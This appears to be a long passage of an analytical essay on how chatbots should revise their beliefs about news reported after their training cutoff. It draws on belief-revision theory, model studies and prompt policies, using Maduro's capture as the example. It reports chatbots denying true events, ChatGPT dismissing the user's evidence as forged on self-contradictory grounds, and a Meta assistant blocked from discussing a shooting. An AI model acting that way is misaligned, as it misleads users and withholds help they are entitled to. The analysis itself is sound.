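A model that assigns a 50 percent probability to Maduro's capture can assign at most 50 percent to his being in office. If it assigns 91 percent to the capture, the limit is 9 percent. It can treat him as the sitting president with any confidence only if it rates the user's report as probably wrong, and it should then tell the user so.

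Anthropic's instruction to give the latest known officeholder is compatible with this if the model states h₀ rather than h. "Maduro was president as of September 2024" remains true whatever has happened since. "Maduro is president, although this may be out of date" is a poor reply to someone who has just reported his capture, because it only adds a disclaimer to the disputed claim. For the letter, the model could address "the President of Venezuela" and ask the user for the name.

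### Answering "if that has happened"

A model that withholds judgement can still be useful by answering conditionally. If a user asks who is running Venezuela now that the Americans have Maduro, the model could reply that it can't confirm the capture. It could add that, if the capture has happened, the likely successor would be the vice president, who was Delcy Rodríguez at its cutoff. On 3 January 2026, this answer would have pointed the user to the right person.

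The philosopher Frank Ramsey explained in 1929 how people assess such conditionals. When two people argue about "If p, will q?" and both doubt p, he wrote, they add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. In the notation of belief revision, this becomes the Ramsey test:

an agent accepts "if φ, then ψ" exactly when ψ ∈ K∗φ

The model supposes the claim c, revises as AGM prescribes and reports the result, without changing its actual beliefs. The Success postulate, which requires the revised belief set to contain c, is harmless here because the model added c only for the sake of argument.

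The Ramsey test is also stricter than the "if" of classical logic. While the model believes not-c, K contains both "if c, then h" and "if c, then not h". The test accepts only the second, because with a sensible ordering K∗c contains not-h. It gives the same answer whether the model believes not-c or has suspended judgement, since adding c to K÷¬c also yields K∗c.

Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that, except in trivial cases, an agent cannot store these conditionals in K with its other beliefs and still obey the AGM postulates. Roughly, if an agent learned something new without giving up any beliefs, the test would require it to keep every conditional it had accepted before. But new information often undermines a conditional. For example, a model should stop accepting "if US forces have Maduro, his vice president is in charge" if it learns that the post was vacant. A chatbot can avoid the problem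 by working out each conditional when asked, instead of storing it as a belief.

A conditional answer is only as good as the model's knowledge of the consequences. The line of succession was settled before the raid, so a model could have learned it in training. How oil prices reacted, or whether the army accepted Rodríguez, depended on events after the cutoff, and putting "if" in front of a guess does not make it more accurate. The model can say what it would expect and why, but should present this as a forecast.

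### Accepting a claim for a task

Repeating "if that has happened" in every sentence soon gets tiresome. If a user wants help editing an article about the capture, the model should just edit the article. This fits a distinction L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman drew in the early 1990s, when they argued that a person can accept a claim, or use it as a premise, without believing it. For example, someone planning building work may base the budget on the highest cost estimate but not bet on it being right. Acceptance in this sense is a choice that can vary with the task, while belief responds to evidence and should stay the same across tasks.

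A model that accepts c for the editing task corrects a sentence that says Maduro still chairs cabinet meetings, because that conflicts with the rest of the article. If the user then asks whether any of this really happened, the model says it can't confirm the events. If it replies, "Yes, US forces captured him on 3 January," it has turned a premise into a belief without new evidence. The risk is greater in long conversations, where the model's own earlier sentences become part of the context and may look like independent statements of fact.

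Anthropic's October 2024 wording came close to this idea by allowing Claude to discuss an event and its implications as the user presented them, while taking no position on whether it occurred. The 2026 prompts still tell Claude to take no position but no longer explicitly permit discussion. Although they don't forbid it, a model could more easily read them as a reason to change the subject, so restoring the older sentence would be an easy improvement.

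A model can accept a user's report when a false report would do little harm outside the task. For example, the user can easily discard an article about a capture that never happened. But a user who asks whether to sell Venezuelan bonds or cancel a relative's flight to Caracas will act on the answer, so the model should say that its advice depends on the report and urge the user to check the report first.

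### When the developer supplies the report

The 24 July version of Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) already contains an exception to the rule, the notice about the export-control suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the general rule, Claude would neither confirm nor deny the suspension to a user who asked with search off. Anthropic instead uses the notice to instruct Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly". Willison (2026) says the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls.

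For this one report, Anthropic asks for ordinary AGM revision, including the Success postulate, which requires the model to accept the new information. A user could type the same facts and get a noncommittal reply. Neither message comes with proof, so the different treatment needs a justification.

Anthropic is a good source on this event because it suspended the access itself and could hardly be mistaken about having done so. This is trust by domain, as in Booth and Hunter's theory, and it would not extend to a notice from Anthropic about Venezuela.

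The company would also find it hard to get away with a lie. It publishes the prompt, outsiders such as Willison track every change, and the notice links to a public statement. The US Department of Commerce, which imposed the controls, could contradict a false notice. By contrast, a user who invents a suspension to test the chatbot risks nothing.

Checking a report against the developer's own notice can change the conclusion a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the prior probability that a developer has suspended a new model is one in a thousand. If a user's message is 1,000 times as likely when the suspension is real as when it is not, the message raises the probability to about 50 percent. If the developer's notice is 100,000 times as likely when the suspension is real, the notice alone raises the probability from one in a thousand to about 99 percent.

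A notice's position in the system prompt isn't enough to make it credible, because any company that builds on the API can put text there, and some will write fiction, make mistakes or try to deceive their own customers. A model should give a notice more weight when the developer has direct knowledge of the subject and would suffer for lying about it, and less weight when the claims flatter the developer. Anthropic is an excellent source on whether it suspended access, but it has an obvious interest in how people see its dispute with the government. Anthropic partly acknowledges this in the notice by asking Claude for a fair account and referring people to the company's statement for more.

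Developers' notices also become outdated. In the July prompt, Anthropic explains that it reroutes some queries from Fable 5 to Opus 5, and calls this situation "very recent". The same phrase appears in the 9 November prompt, more than three months later. Searching might not help with the suspension either. In a note on its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic apologized for the disruption and promised to restore access as soon as possible. A model that found only this note would conclude that the suspension was still in force, which is why the dates in the export-control notice are useful.

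### What withholding costs

One objection to withholding judgement is that it is unhelpful when the event is widely known. A user who mentions Maduro's capture in passing, months after the raid, doesn't want to hear that the model can neither confirm nor deny it. That reply can also sound like doubt, even when the model avoids words such as "rumor".

The model can avoid much of this problem by doing the task on the assumption that the capture happened. Confirming the capture would add nothing, because the model's only evidence is the user's message. It may even mislead, because someone who asks about a dubious post they have seen may count the model's "yes" as a second source, when the model has only repeated the post's claim.

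But "I can't know either way" is not quite honest if the model assigns the capture a 91 percent probability. Anthropic has Claude imitate a well-informed person, who would usually believe an apparently sincere stranger's report that a president had fallen from power and ask what happened. The reply "I have no record of that, but it may well have happened since my training ended" gives the user more information without confirming the report.

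Higher stakes strengthen the case for withholding judgement. In its November prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude to look up the product label before stating a child's dose of over-the-counter medicine, and to give no figure from memory if it can't find the label. A wrong dose could injure the child, and the parent can read the correct one on the box.

A second objection is that the rule treats plausible and absurd claims alike. Taken literally, it has a model give the same answer to a user who reports that Maduro has lost power and to one who reports that he has become invisible. By declining to deny either claim, the model makes the absurd one seem more credible than it is and the plausible one seem less credible.

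The rule's wording leaves some room for rejecting a report outright. It covers claims that Claude can't verify without search, and a model can reject a claim that contradicts the laws of nature without searching, because those laws don't change after a cutoff. Formally, the model should contract by not-φ only if φ is credible enough to be worth considering, as in the two-level version of credibility-limited revision. But the model then has to judge how credible a report is before withholding judgement on it, including how much could have changed since its cutoff, and it will sometimes refuse to consider something true.

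Withholding judgement until the report is checked works only if somebody checks it. A model without a search tool can only ask the user to check, and the user may not bother. Even a model that has one may not use it, as happened with several chatbots that denied real news. The policy can also become a refusal to discuss a subject at all, as when Meta blocked its assistant from answering questions about the 2024 shooting of Donald Trump.

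Developers can address a model's failure to use its search tool by making search the default, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5. In its April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic similarly tells Claude to use a tool that could supply missing information before asking the person to look it up. Anthropic also warns in the Sonnet 4.5 prompt against overconfidence about search results "or lack thereof", which is sensible in the first hour after an event, when an empty search means little. A model without search has no comparable fix. It can answer conditionally and tell the user where to check, but unless it also counts the user's later messages as evidence, an unchecked report will stay unresolved for the rest of the conversation, however many true details the user adds.

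## Revising again as further reports arrive

News of a big event usually arrives as a series of reports, denials and confirmations, with corrections following for days. A chatbot that reads these in turn has to revise beliefs it has only just revised. This can go badly, as when xAI's Grok reversed its answers about the shooting of Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

AGM offers little help here. It takes an agent's beliefs and their ordering and returns new beliefs, but it doesn't return a new ordering, which the agent needs for the next revision. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, repeat an observation by Abhaya Nayak and colleagues that AGM has only one interesting consequence for a second revision:

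If ¬ψ ∉ K∗φ, then (K∗φ)∗ψ = K∗(φ∧ψ)

If the second report is consistent with what the agent believes after the first, the two reports have the same effect as one compound report. This rule covers a user who reports Maduro's capture and then adds that Delcy Rodríguez has taken over. It doesn't cover a denial, which contradicts the belief the model has just adopted.

After the model accepts the capture, AGM determines which situations are now closest, but the rest can be in any order. The closest situation without a capture could be one in which the army governs Venezuela. If a news site then denied the capture, the model would conclude that the army had taken over, even though nobody had mentioned the army and each step satisfied all eight postulates.

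### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

In *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, Darwiche and Pearl (1997) argued that AGM is too weak to prevent such responses and proposed four more postulates. In the table, K stands for the agent's beliefs together with their ordering, and the equals sign means the resulting beliefs are the same.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If ψ implies φ, then (K∗φ)∗ψ = K∗ψ | A more specific second report makes the first redundant. |
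| C2 | If ψ implies ¬φ, then (K∗φ)∗ψ = K∗ψ | A second report that contradicts the first cancels it. |
| C3 | If φ ∈ K∗ψ, then φ ∈ (K∗φ)∗ψ | If ψ alone would make the agent believe φ, hearing φ first does not prevent this. |
| C4 | If ¬φ ∉ K∗ψ, then ¬φ ∉ (K∗φ)∗ψ | If ψ alone would not make the agent reject φ, hearing φ first does not make it do so. |

To illustrate C3, suppose a user writes that Maduro has appeared in a New York courtroom. If this report alone would convince the model that US forces captured him, the model should still draw that conclusion after an earlier report of the capture.

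Each postulate corresponds to a condition on the ordering. When an agent revises by φ, C1 preserves the order among the situations where φ is true, and C2 preserves the order among those where φ is false. C3 and C4 prevent any situation where φ is true from moving down the ordering relative to one where φ is false.

C2 rules out the imaginary army takeover. The model believed not-c before anyone reported the capture, so revising by not-c then would have changed nothing. C2 therefore requires a denial to restore the model's original beliefs, including that Maduro is in office. Recovery, the postulate that lets an agent regain beliefs it gave up, is based on the same idea, and *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* makes the connection explicit.

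The main objection to C2 is that when one part of a report is denied, the model can lose its belief in the other parts. Suppose a user pastes an article stating that US forces have captured Maduro and that Venezuela's oil minister has resigned, and the model had no opinion about the minister. A news site then denies the capture. The denial contradicts the article taken as a whole, so C2 requires the model to believe only what it would have believed after the denial alone. The model therefore loses its belief in the resignation, which nobody has disputed. In Delgrande and Jin's extreme version, an agent with no other beliefs accepts a trillion facts in one report, learns that one of them is false, and loses all the others.

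Delgrande and Jin don't think this refutes C2. If the same source supplied both claims and was wrong about one, giving up the other can be sensible. C2 is also the only one of the four postulates that excludes full-meet revision, in which an agent that hears something surprising forgets everything else.

One proposed solution is to let an agent revise its beliefs by a set of separate claims as well as by a single compound claim. If the model treats the capture and the resignation as separate claims, it can give up one and keep the other. But which claims it should separate depends on why the article was wrong. If a newspaper trusted a bad source in Caracas, its report about the oil minister may still be accurate, but if the user made up the article, the model has no reason to believe any of it.

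### Three rules for the next ordering

The four postulates still permit many ways to reorder the situations. To compare them, it helps to say who governs if Maduro doesn't. Let M, V and A be the situations in which Maduro, his vice president or the army governs and US forces have not captured Maduro. Mc, Vc and Ac are the same situations with the capture. The model starts with this ordering, from most to least plausible:

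M < V < Vc < A = Ac < Mc

This ordering adds a possible army takeover to the earlier sensible ordering. A and Ac are tied because, if the army had taken over, the model would have no basis for judging whether the Americans held Maduro.

When an agent revises by φ, three well-known rules reorder the situations as follows:

- **Natural revision**, from Boutilier, moves the closest situations where φ is true to the front and leaves the rest as they were.
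- **Lexicographic revision**, from Nayak, moves every situation where φ is true ahead of every situation where it is false, and keeps the order within each group.
- **Restrained revision**, from Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, does the same as natural revision but also breaks any remaining ties in favor of φ.

Now suppose that a user reports the capture, a news site denies it and a second site confirms it.

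| Step | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports c | Vc < M < V < A = Ac < Mc | Vc < M < V < Ac < A < Mc | Vc < Ac < Mc < M < V < A |
| First site denies c | M < Vc < V < A = Ac < Mc | M < Vc < V < Ac < A < Mc | M < V < A < Vc < Ac < Mc |
| Second site confirms c | Vc < M < V < A = Ac < Mc | Vc < M < V < Ac < A < Mc | Vc < Ac < Mc < M < V < A |

The model believes the situation at the front, which is the same under all three rules after each of the first three reports. It accepts the capture, then believes that Maduro is in office, then accepts the capture again. The rules produce different beliefs only when a fourth report contradicts the belief that the vice president governs.

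| Fourth report | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army governs. | No opinion on the capture | Captured | Captured |
| Maduro governs. | Not captured | Not captured | Captured, and governing from jail |

Natural revision does badly on the first of these. Two sources have reported the capture, and an army takeover is no evidence against it, but the model behaves as if it had received neither report. Booth and Meyer repeat an example from Darwiche and Pearl in which you see an animal that looks like a bird, notice that it is red, and then learn from an expert that it isn't a bird. Natural revision makes you stop believing that it is red.

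Lexicographic revision does badly on the second. It gives up the rule that captives don't govern because the report of the capture is more recent. Booth and Meyer have a similar example. You see a red creature too far away to identify, and a local tells you if it is red, it is a bird. When it comes closer and is clearly not a bird, lexicographic revision has you keep what the local told you and conclude that the creature isn't red.

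Restrained revision handles both reports well but has its own problems. Suppose the model has received only the user's report and the first site's denial, and then learns that the army governs. With restrained revision, it concludes that US forces have captured Maduro, because the user's report broke the tie between A and Ac and the denial did not restore it. Booth and Meyer prove a general version of this result and present it as a way of preserving older information. For news it looks more like a defect, since a hoax debunked within minutes could still affect what the model believes about a later coup.

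The two-bill example also favors lexicographic revision. The model believes that exactly one of bills A and B is law, and a user says that A is law and later that B is law. Restrained revision leads it to believe that only B is law, while lexicographic revision leads it to believe that both are. Legislators could easily have passed the second bill since the cutoff, so it is more sensible to believe that both are law. Booth and Meyer call for a principled way to choose among revision rules by context, and they don't claim that any one rule is best everywhere.

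Another argument for lexicographic revision comes from learning theory. Aravanis cites work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets showing that, under suitable assumptions, lexicographic revision is a universal method for reaching the truth, while natural revision in general is not. But some of the related results Aravanis cites assume that every report is true, which a chatbot can't assume about news.

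A more serious problem is that, in each column, the ordering after the third report is identical to the ordering after the first, so the model keeps no record of the second source that confirmed the capture. Because all three rules obey the Success postulate, one more denial would make the model reject the capture, even if fifty sites had confirmed it. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis et al., 2019) also concludes that an ordering of situations is not enough to represent a belief state, because the postulates allow policies that no ordering can express.

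### Giving each report a strength

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed a theory that replaces the ordering with numbers. A ranking function ρ gives each situation a whole number that measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it, and at least one situation has rank 0. A claim's rank is the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true. The agent believes a claim if its negation has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief. As *Ranking Functions* (2012) explains, the agent does not necessarily believe a claim with rank 0, because its negation may also have rank 0, in which case the agent has no opinion.

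In Spohn's original update rule, the agent specifies how firmly it will believe the new claim afterward. The agent therefore always accepts the claim, and Spohn notes that his rules entail the standard AGM axioms. A variant from Prakash Shenoy suits news better, because it attaches the number to the evidence. If a report of φ has strength s, then

ρ′(w) = ρ(w) − m if φ is true in situation w

ρ′(w) = ρ(w) + s − m if φ is false in w

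where m is whatever number brings the lowest rank back to 0. The report makes every situation in which it is false less plausible by s steps, relative to the others.

The table uses the same three reports, with made-up strengths of 3 for the user's report, 2 for the denial and 4 for the confirmation. Mc starts at 6 because the model assigns a very high probability to the claim that captives don't govern.

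| Step | M | V | A | Vc | Ac | Mc | Belief and firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | not-c, 2 |
| User reports c (3) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | c, 1 |
| First site denies c (2) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | not-c, 1 |
| Second site confirms c (4) | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | c, 3 |

After the third report, the model believes more firmly than it did after the first that US forces have captured Maduro. Another denial of strength 2 would lower the firmness from 3 to 1, but the model would still hold the belief. The same denial would reverse the belief under any of the three ordering rules.

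A report too weak to reverse the model's belief can also make that belief less firm. If the user's report had strength 1, the model would still believe not-c, with firmness 1, and a second report of strength 2 would then convince it of c. Some theories of orderings allow for this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "improvement", an operation that makes a claim more plausible without necessarily making the agent believe it. But an improved ordering doesn't record how much each report contributed.

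Because ranks are numerical, the model can undo a report's effect by subtraction. If the second site retracts its story, the model subtracts 4 from the ranks of M, V and A and brings the lowest rank back to 0, which restores the ranks in the row above. If the user instead admits to inventing the capture, the model subtracts 3 from the ranks of those same situations. M and Vc then both have rank 0, so the model has no opinion about whether US forces have captured Maduro. It can undo the user's report even though that report came first and two others have arrived since. The model needs a record of each report and its strength, because the ranks alone don't show what to subtract.

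Ranks also produce sensible results for the two possible fourth reports. If the army governs, Ac has rank 1 and A has rank 6, so the model still believes the capture happened. If Maduro governs, M has rank 3 and Mc has rank 4, so the model concludes that US forces never captured him. If the model has received only the user's report and the denial before it learns of an army takeover, its belief about the capture depends on which of the two was stronger. With restrained revision, the user's report would prevail even if the denial came from a far better source.

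Ranks are close to probabilities on a logarithmic scale. If each step is a factor of ten, the starting rank of 2 and the user's strength of 3 match the prior odds of 1 to 99 and likelihood ratio of 1,000 in the earlier Bayesian example. An advantage of ranks is that they also determine what the agent believes outright, without a probability threshold, and this set of beliefs includes everything that follows logically from them. The disadvantage is that ranks are coarse, and as with entrenchment, small doubts about many separate claims don't add up when the agent considers the claims together.

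This method still requires an estimate of each report's strength, and adding the strengths is correct only when the reports are independent. If the second site just copied the user's post, its confirmation should have a strength of about 0.

### Whether language models keep track of the evidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models represent how much evidence supports a belief, as well as the belief itself. They used coin tosses, for which the right answer is known exactly. If an observer has no initial opinion about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

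(k+1)/(n+2)

Suppose one observer has seen one head in two coin tosses and another has seen 32 heads in 64. Both estimate a 50 percent chance of heads. If the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the first observer's estimate rises to 70 percent and the second's only to about 55 percent.

Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, either a written record of coin tosses or a summary of them, such as "48 heads and 16 tails". They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the model's estimate moved, which let them calculate how many new tosses the old evidence counted for. An ideal observer would give 64 old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether given the record or the summary.

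The models gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when they were presented as a record, and between 9 and 151 when they were presented as a summary. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. The weight also depended on the wording of the question. Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model, gave a summary of 64 tosses the weight of 9 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, and 25 when asked about the next toss.

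The clearest test compared records and summaries that had led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other. After the same 16 new tosses, four of the six models changed their estimates 1.6 to 2.2 times as much when they had started from the summary as when they had started from the record. Qwen3.8-27B did the opposite, changing its estimate 2.5 times as much when it had started from the record. Qwen3-32B treated the two alike. Because the errors go in both directions, a developer can't correct them by telling every model to trust summaries more.

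Li and colleagues suggest that the models keep an answer but not the evidence behind it, and work out the answer's weight again each time from the text they reread. The results for models that reason before answering support this. When three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, they weighted the 64 tosses as if there were 58 to 67, whether the tosses were given as a summary or a record. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among newer proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the matching record. Opus 5.5 always reasons first, so its result doesn't show whether it would do as well without reasoning.

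Coin tosses are much simpler than news, where reports differ in reliability and may copy one another, so the results are more worrying. The study also gave the models a source's stated probability of heads and that source's past accuracy. Only Qwen3-32B both discounted the less reliable source and abandoned it when the tosses contradicted it.

However, when the prompt instructed the models to assume a certain probability and the question asked for the expected number of heads, none of them revised that probability after new tosses. If models treat news the same way, later evidence may not easily correct a notice that a developer words as an instruction, so a dated statement of fact would be safer.

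### When a source withdraws its report

A retraction is different from a denial. Suppose two sites confirm Maduro's capture, and one later withdraws its story because it can't vouch for its source. The model should disregard the withdrawn story and reassess the claim using the remaining evidence, including the other site's report. It shouldn't treat the retraction as evidence that the capture didn't happen.

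Language models often make this mistake. In the selection task described earlier, they often abandoned an answer that other evidence still supported. Park and colleagues also adapted three established reasoning tests. These are the average accuracies of ten models that answered without reasoning first:

| Test | Before the withdrawal | After, if the answer should stay | After, if the answer should change |
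|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (following events in a story) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO (logic in everyday language) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter (chains of simple rules) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

Models show the same weakness on FOLIO and ProofWriter as on the selection task, but not on bAbI, so they don't always overreact to a withdrawal. The ProofWriter result is harder to interpret because the models got almost half the questions wrong the first time. Across all four tasks, accuracy on answers that should have stayed the same fell by an average of 30.3 points, or 10.7 points when the models reasoned briefly before answering the second time.

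Instructing the models to take more care improved accuracy only slightly. In five of the models, an instruction to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on these answers by an average of 3.2 points, while a general instruction to be accurate raised it by 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on withdrawals helped much more, but mainly on the kind of task used in training. A model that has learned to handle withdrawn premises in logic puzzles may therefore still mishandle a newspaper's retraction.

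In another experiment, Park and colleagues blocked information from passing directly to the last word of the prompt from either the original evidence or the model's first answer. On the selection task, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points when the answer should have stayed the same, while blocking the first answer made almost no difference. This is consistent with models reworking their conclusions from the text, although the other three tasks showed no consistent pattern.

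An earlier test, Belief-R (Wilie and colleagues, 2024), gave models premises that supported a conclusion, then added a premise that sometimes undermined it. Models that were good at giving up a conclusion were often worse at keeping one when the new premise didn't matter. The models tested are now old, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that the tendency has lasted. A test made up entirely of corrections is therefore misleading, because a model could score well by revising its conclusion every time.

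### Whether the order of reports should matter

With ranks, the three reports about Maduro lead to the same result in any order. The model starts with a firmness of 2 against the capture. The user and the second site together add 7 in favor, and the first site adds 2 against, which leaves 3 in favor. With natural, restrained and lexicographic revision, the model always believes the last report, so if it reads the first site's denial last, it believes that Maduro is in office.

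Believing whichever report was read last is a poor way to read search results, because the search engine chooses their order, usually by how well they match the query. A model that did this would base its belief about whether US forces had captured Maduro on that order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative called merging, which treats old and new information equally, so combining K with a report gives the same result as combining the report with K.

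The reasons to favor a later report depend on when it was written and what its writer knew, not on when the model reads it. An account from the day after a raid is usually better informed than one from the first hour, even if the model reads the first-hour account second. If US forces captured Maduro in January and released him in June, reports of both events could be true, and the model would need the dates of the events to work out where he is now.

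Some reports also depend on earlier ones. A retraction makes sense only if the model knows which story it withdraws. A site that confirms the capture after seeing another site's denial has probably checked more carefully, so its confirmation may be stronger evidence than the same words an hour earlier. A model can account for this using the reports' dates and their references to each other. Once it has, the order in which the reports entered the conversation should not affect its beliefs.

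### When the conversation ends

Each new conversation starts from the model's weights, so the model believes not-c as firmly as it did originally, and the user's report is again the first it has received. The Darwiche-Pearl postulates can govern how a model revises its beliefs within a conversation, but they don't apply between conversations because the revised state isn't carried over.

One benefit of this is that a user who talks a chatbot into believing a hoax misleads it only in that conversation. But confirmations from different users don't accumulate either, since each user's report has a strength of 3 against the same starting belief.

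Part of the state can disappear sooner, when software drops the oldest messages of a long chat. In the ranking example, if the software drops the user's report but keeps the denial and the confirmation, the model is neutral about the capture, just as it would be if the user had admitted to making the report up. This happens even though nobody has withdrawn anything, and the model may have no sign that a report is missing.

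Memory features can carry a belief into the next conversation, but a short summary loses most of what the model needs to revise that belief. An entry such as "US forces captured Maduro in January 2026" doesn't show whether the evidence was one joke or fifty newspaper reports. If a site later retracts its story, the model can't tell whether that story was part of the evidence. A better entry would list each report with its source and date, and note any retractions. The probabilities in Singh's memory system record how confident the system was, but not which statements that confidence was based on.

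Li and colleagues likewise recommend that memory summaries preserve the weight of a belief as well as its content. They warn that recording the amount of evidence helps only if the model also uses it in its calculations. Most of the models they tested did not do this without a reasoning step.

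## Cases in which chatbots denied or accepted real events

ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture is one of several cases in which a chatbot rejected true news and someone published enough of the exchange to show how it went wrong. The others date from July 2024 to May 2026 and involve chatbots from Meta, Google, Perplexity and xAI as well as OpenAI. Most of these companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The cases also can't show how often chatbots reject true news, because people mostly post the conversations that go badly. Measuring that rate takes a systematic test, and *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting.

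### Denials without a search

A little before 9 am Eastern time on 3 January 2026, the magazine Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. It also asked Perplexity, an AI search engine that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the two worst replies. ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media and talk of sanctions. Perplexity rejected the premise and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not get the news wrong.

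A search could have found an Associated Press report of the capture, which was online by 8:35 that morning (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026).

If the raid had been a hoax, both denials would have been good answers, because they challenged the question's assumption that the capture had happened. The systems were wrong to treat their lack of a record as evidence that no raid had happened. Without a search, a model has no record of anything after its cutoff, so the missing record was not evidence either way.

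CJR calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it gave a date for its information. That seems generous, because the date applied only to the claim that Maduro was president. The same answer stated, with no date, that the United States had not captured him, but he could have been in office in late 2025 and in custody on 3 January.

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. This crude way of judging the source first was counterproductive here, because checking is especially useful when a question looks like a hoax, and the flag apparently led to less checking.

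Wired describes the wrong answers as expected behavior for models with a training cutoff. CJR objects that ChatGPT got the answer right once it searched, and calls the failure to search a product defect. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired did, found that the problem was gone, and suspects that OpenAI had patched it. Both explanations could be partly right. But a patch for one story doesn't fix errors about the next, and by April ChatGPT was denying the capture again.

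On 5 January, the same day it answered CJR correctly, ChatGPT gave a Republic World reporter several wrong answers. For *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), the reporter put the same questions to four chatbots. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture and cited sources. ChatGPT also drew on news articles, but presented them as speculation. Asked whether the capture was the beginning of a US takeover, it answered "Not yet in the strict sense", which implies that the capture had happened. But when asked about international law, it called the event fictitious and said that Trump was not the sitting president.

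Republic World gives the model's cutoff as 31 August 2025, seven months after Trump's inauguration, so the cutoff can't explain that last claim. The claim would make more sense from the version Wired used, because its training data ended while Joe Biden was president. ChatGPT may have searched for some answers and drawn others from older stored knowledge, without using what it had already found.

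### Evidence that could only count against the report

In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* reproduces a long conversation from April 2026, more than three months after the raid, in which ChatGPT insisted that Maduro was still in power. The blogger kept supplying evidence, and ChatGPT kept finding reasons to reject it:

| Evidence | ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|
| A list of outlets that had reported the capture, including CNN and NPR | Search tools can invent such lists, so the blogger should paste an actual article. |
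| A BBC article from January | It had spacing errors in the byline and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT", so it was probably a fabrication. |
| An Associated Press article from April | It was too coherent, and the world's reaction was missing. |
| An extract from Trump's State of the Union address | It read like an exaggerated imitation of Trump. |
| The full text of the address | It contained too many enormous events to be real. |
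| Headlines about a soldier who had won about $400,000 betting on Maduro's removal | The betting story was probably real, but the raid still needed scrutiny. |

ChatGPT then offered to look into whether the capture had really happened. When the blogger told it to go ahead, it concluded that a US operation had probably removed Maduro and that he was in US custody. It cited no new source and relied on material already in the conversation, most of which it had just dismissed as fake. The transcript doesn't show whether search was on.

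One of its objections was sound, because all the documents had come through the same user, and a determined hoaxer could have forged every one. That made them much weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports, but still evidence, because most hoaxers would not go to so much trouble. In the earlier made-up example, a stranger's question raised the probability of the capture from 1 percent to 91 percent. If a sincere user is ten times as likely as a hoaxer to follow up with a full article, the article raises it to 99 percent.

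ChatGPT's other objections were worse. It took the BBC article's flaws as signs of forgery, although spacing errors and stray advertising labels are what people usually get when they copy text from a web page. It then wrote of the AP article that "the more 'authentic' it looks, the more revealing the seams become". These can't both be signs of forgery. Let F mean that an article is a forgery and s that it has visible flaws. Then

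P(F) = P(F | s) × P(s) + P(F | not-s) × P(not-s)

The probability that an article is forged, before a model checks it for flaws, is a weighted average of the probabilities after finding flaws and after finding none. If finding flaws raises the probability, finding none must lower it. A model that raises the probability in both cases is reaching the same conclusion regardless of what the article contains.

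ChatGPT objected that the State of the Union address mentioned too much. Besides the raid, the address covered a US operation in Iran, a NATO agreement to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense, and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. All of these things had happened, but ChatGPT considered the combination impossible. Price's lottery reply to Hume applies here. Any particular list of a year's surprises is very improbable in advance, but every year produces some such list, and a president's annual address is a natural place to find it. ChatGPT had several outdated beliefs, and it counted each true statement that contradicted one of them as a further reason to distrust the speech.

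The same thing had happened in an earlier conversation, when the blogger asked about a Facebook post claiming that Japan, under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, had banned Israeli tourists. ChatGPT called the story false, as the blogger expected. But one of its main reasons was that Takaichi was not prime minister, although she had been in office since October 2025. A hoax that named the previous prime minister would have passed this check. Checking a report's details is a good way to judge its source, provided that the model checks them against facts that don't go out of date.

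ChatGPT also argued repeatedly that a real capture would have led to emergency UN sessions, market turmoil and constant coverage, and that none of this had occurred. A real capture would have had these effects, so a search that found no sign of them months later would be strong evidence against the raid. But nothing in the conversation suggests that ChatGPT had searched. It used what it had learned before the raid to make claims about what happened afterward.

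### Refusing to believe the date

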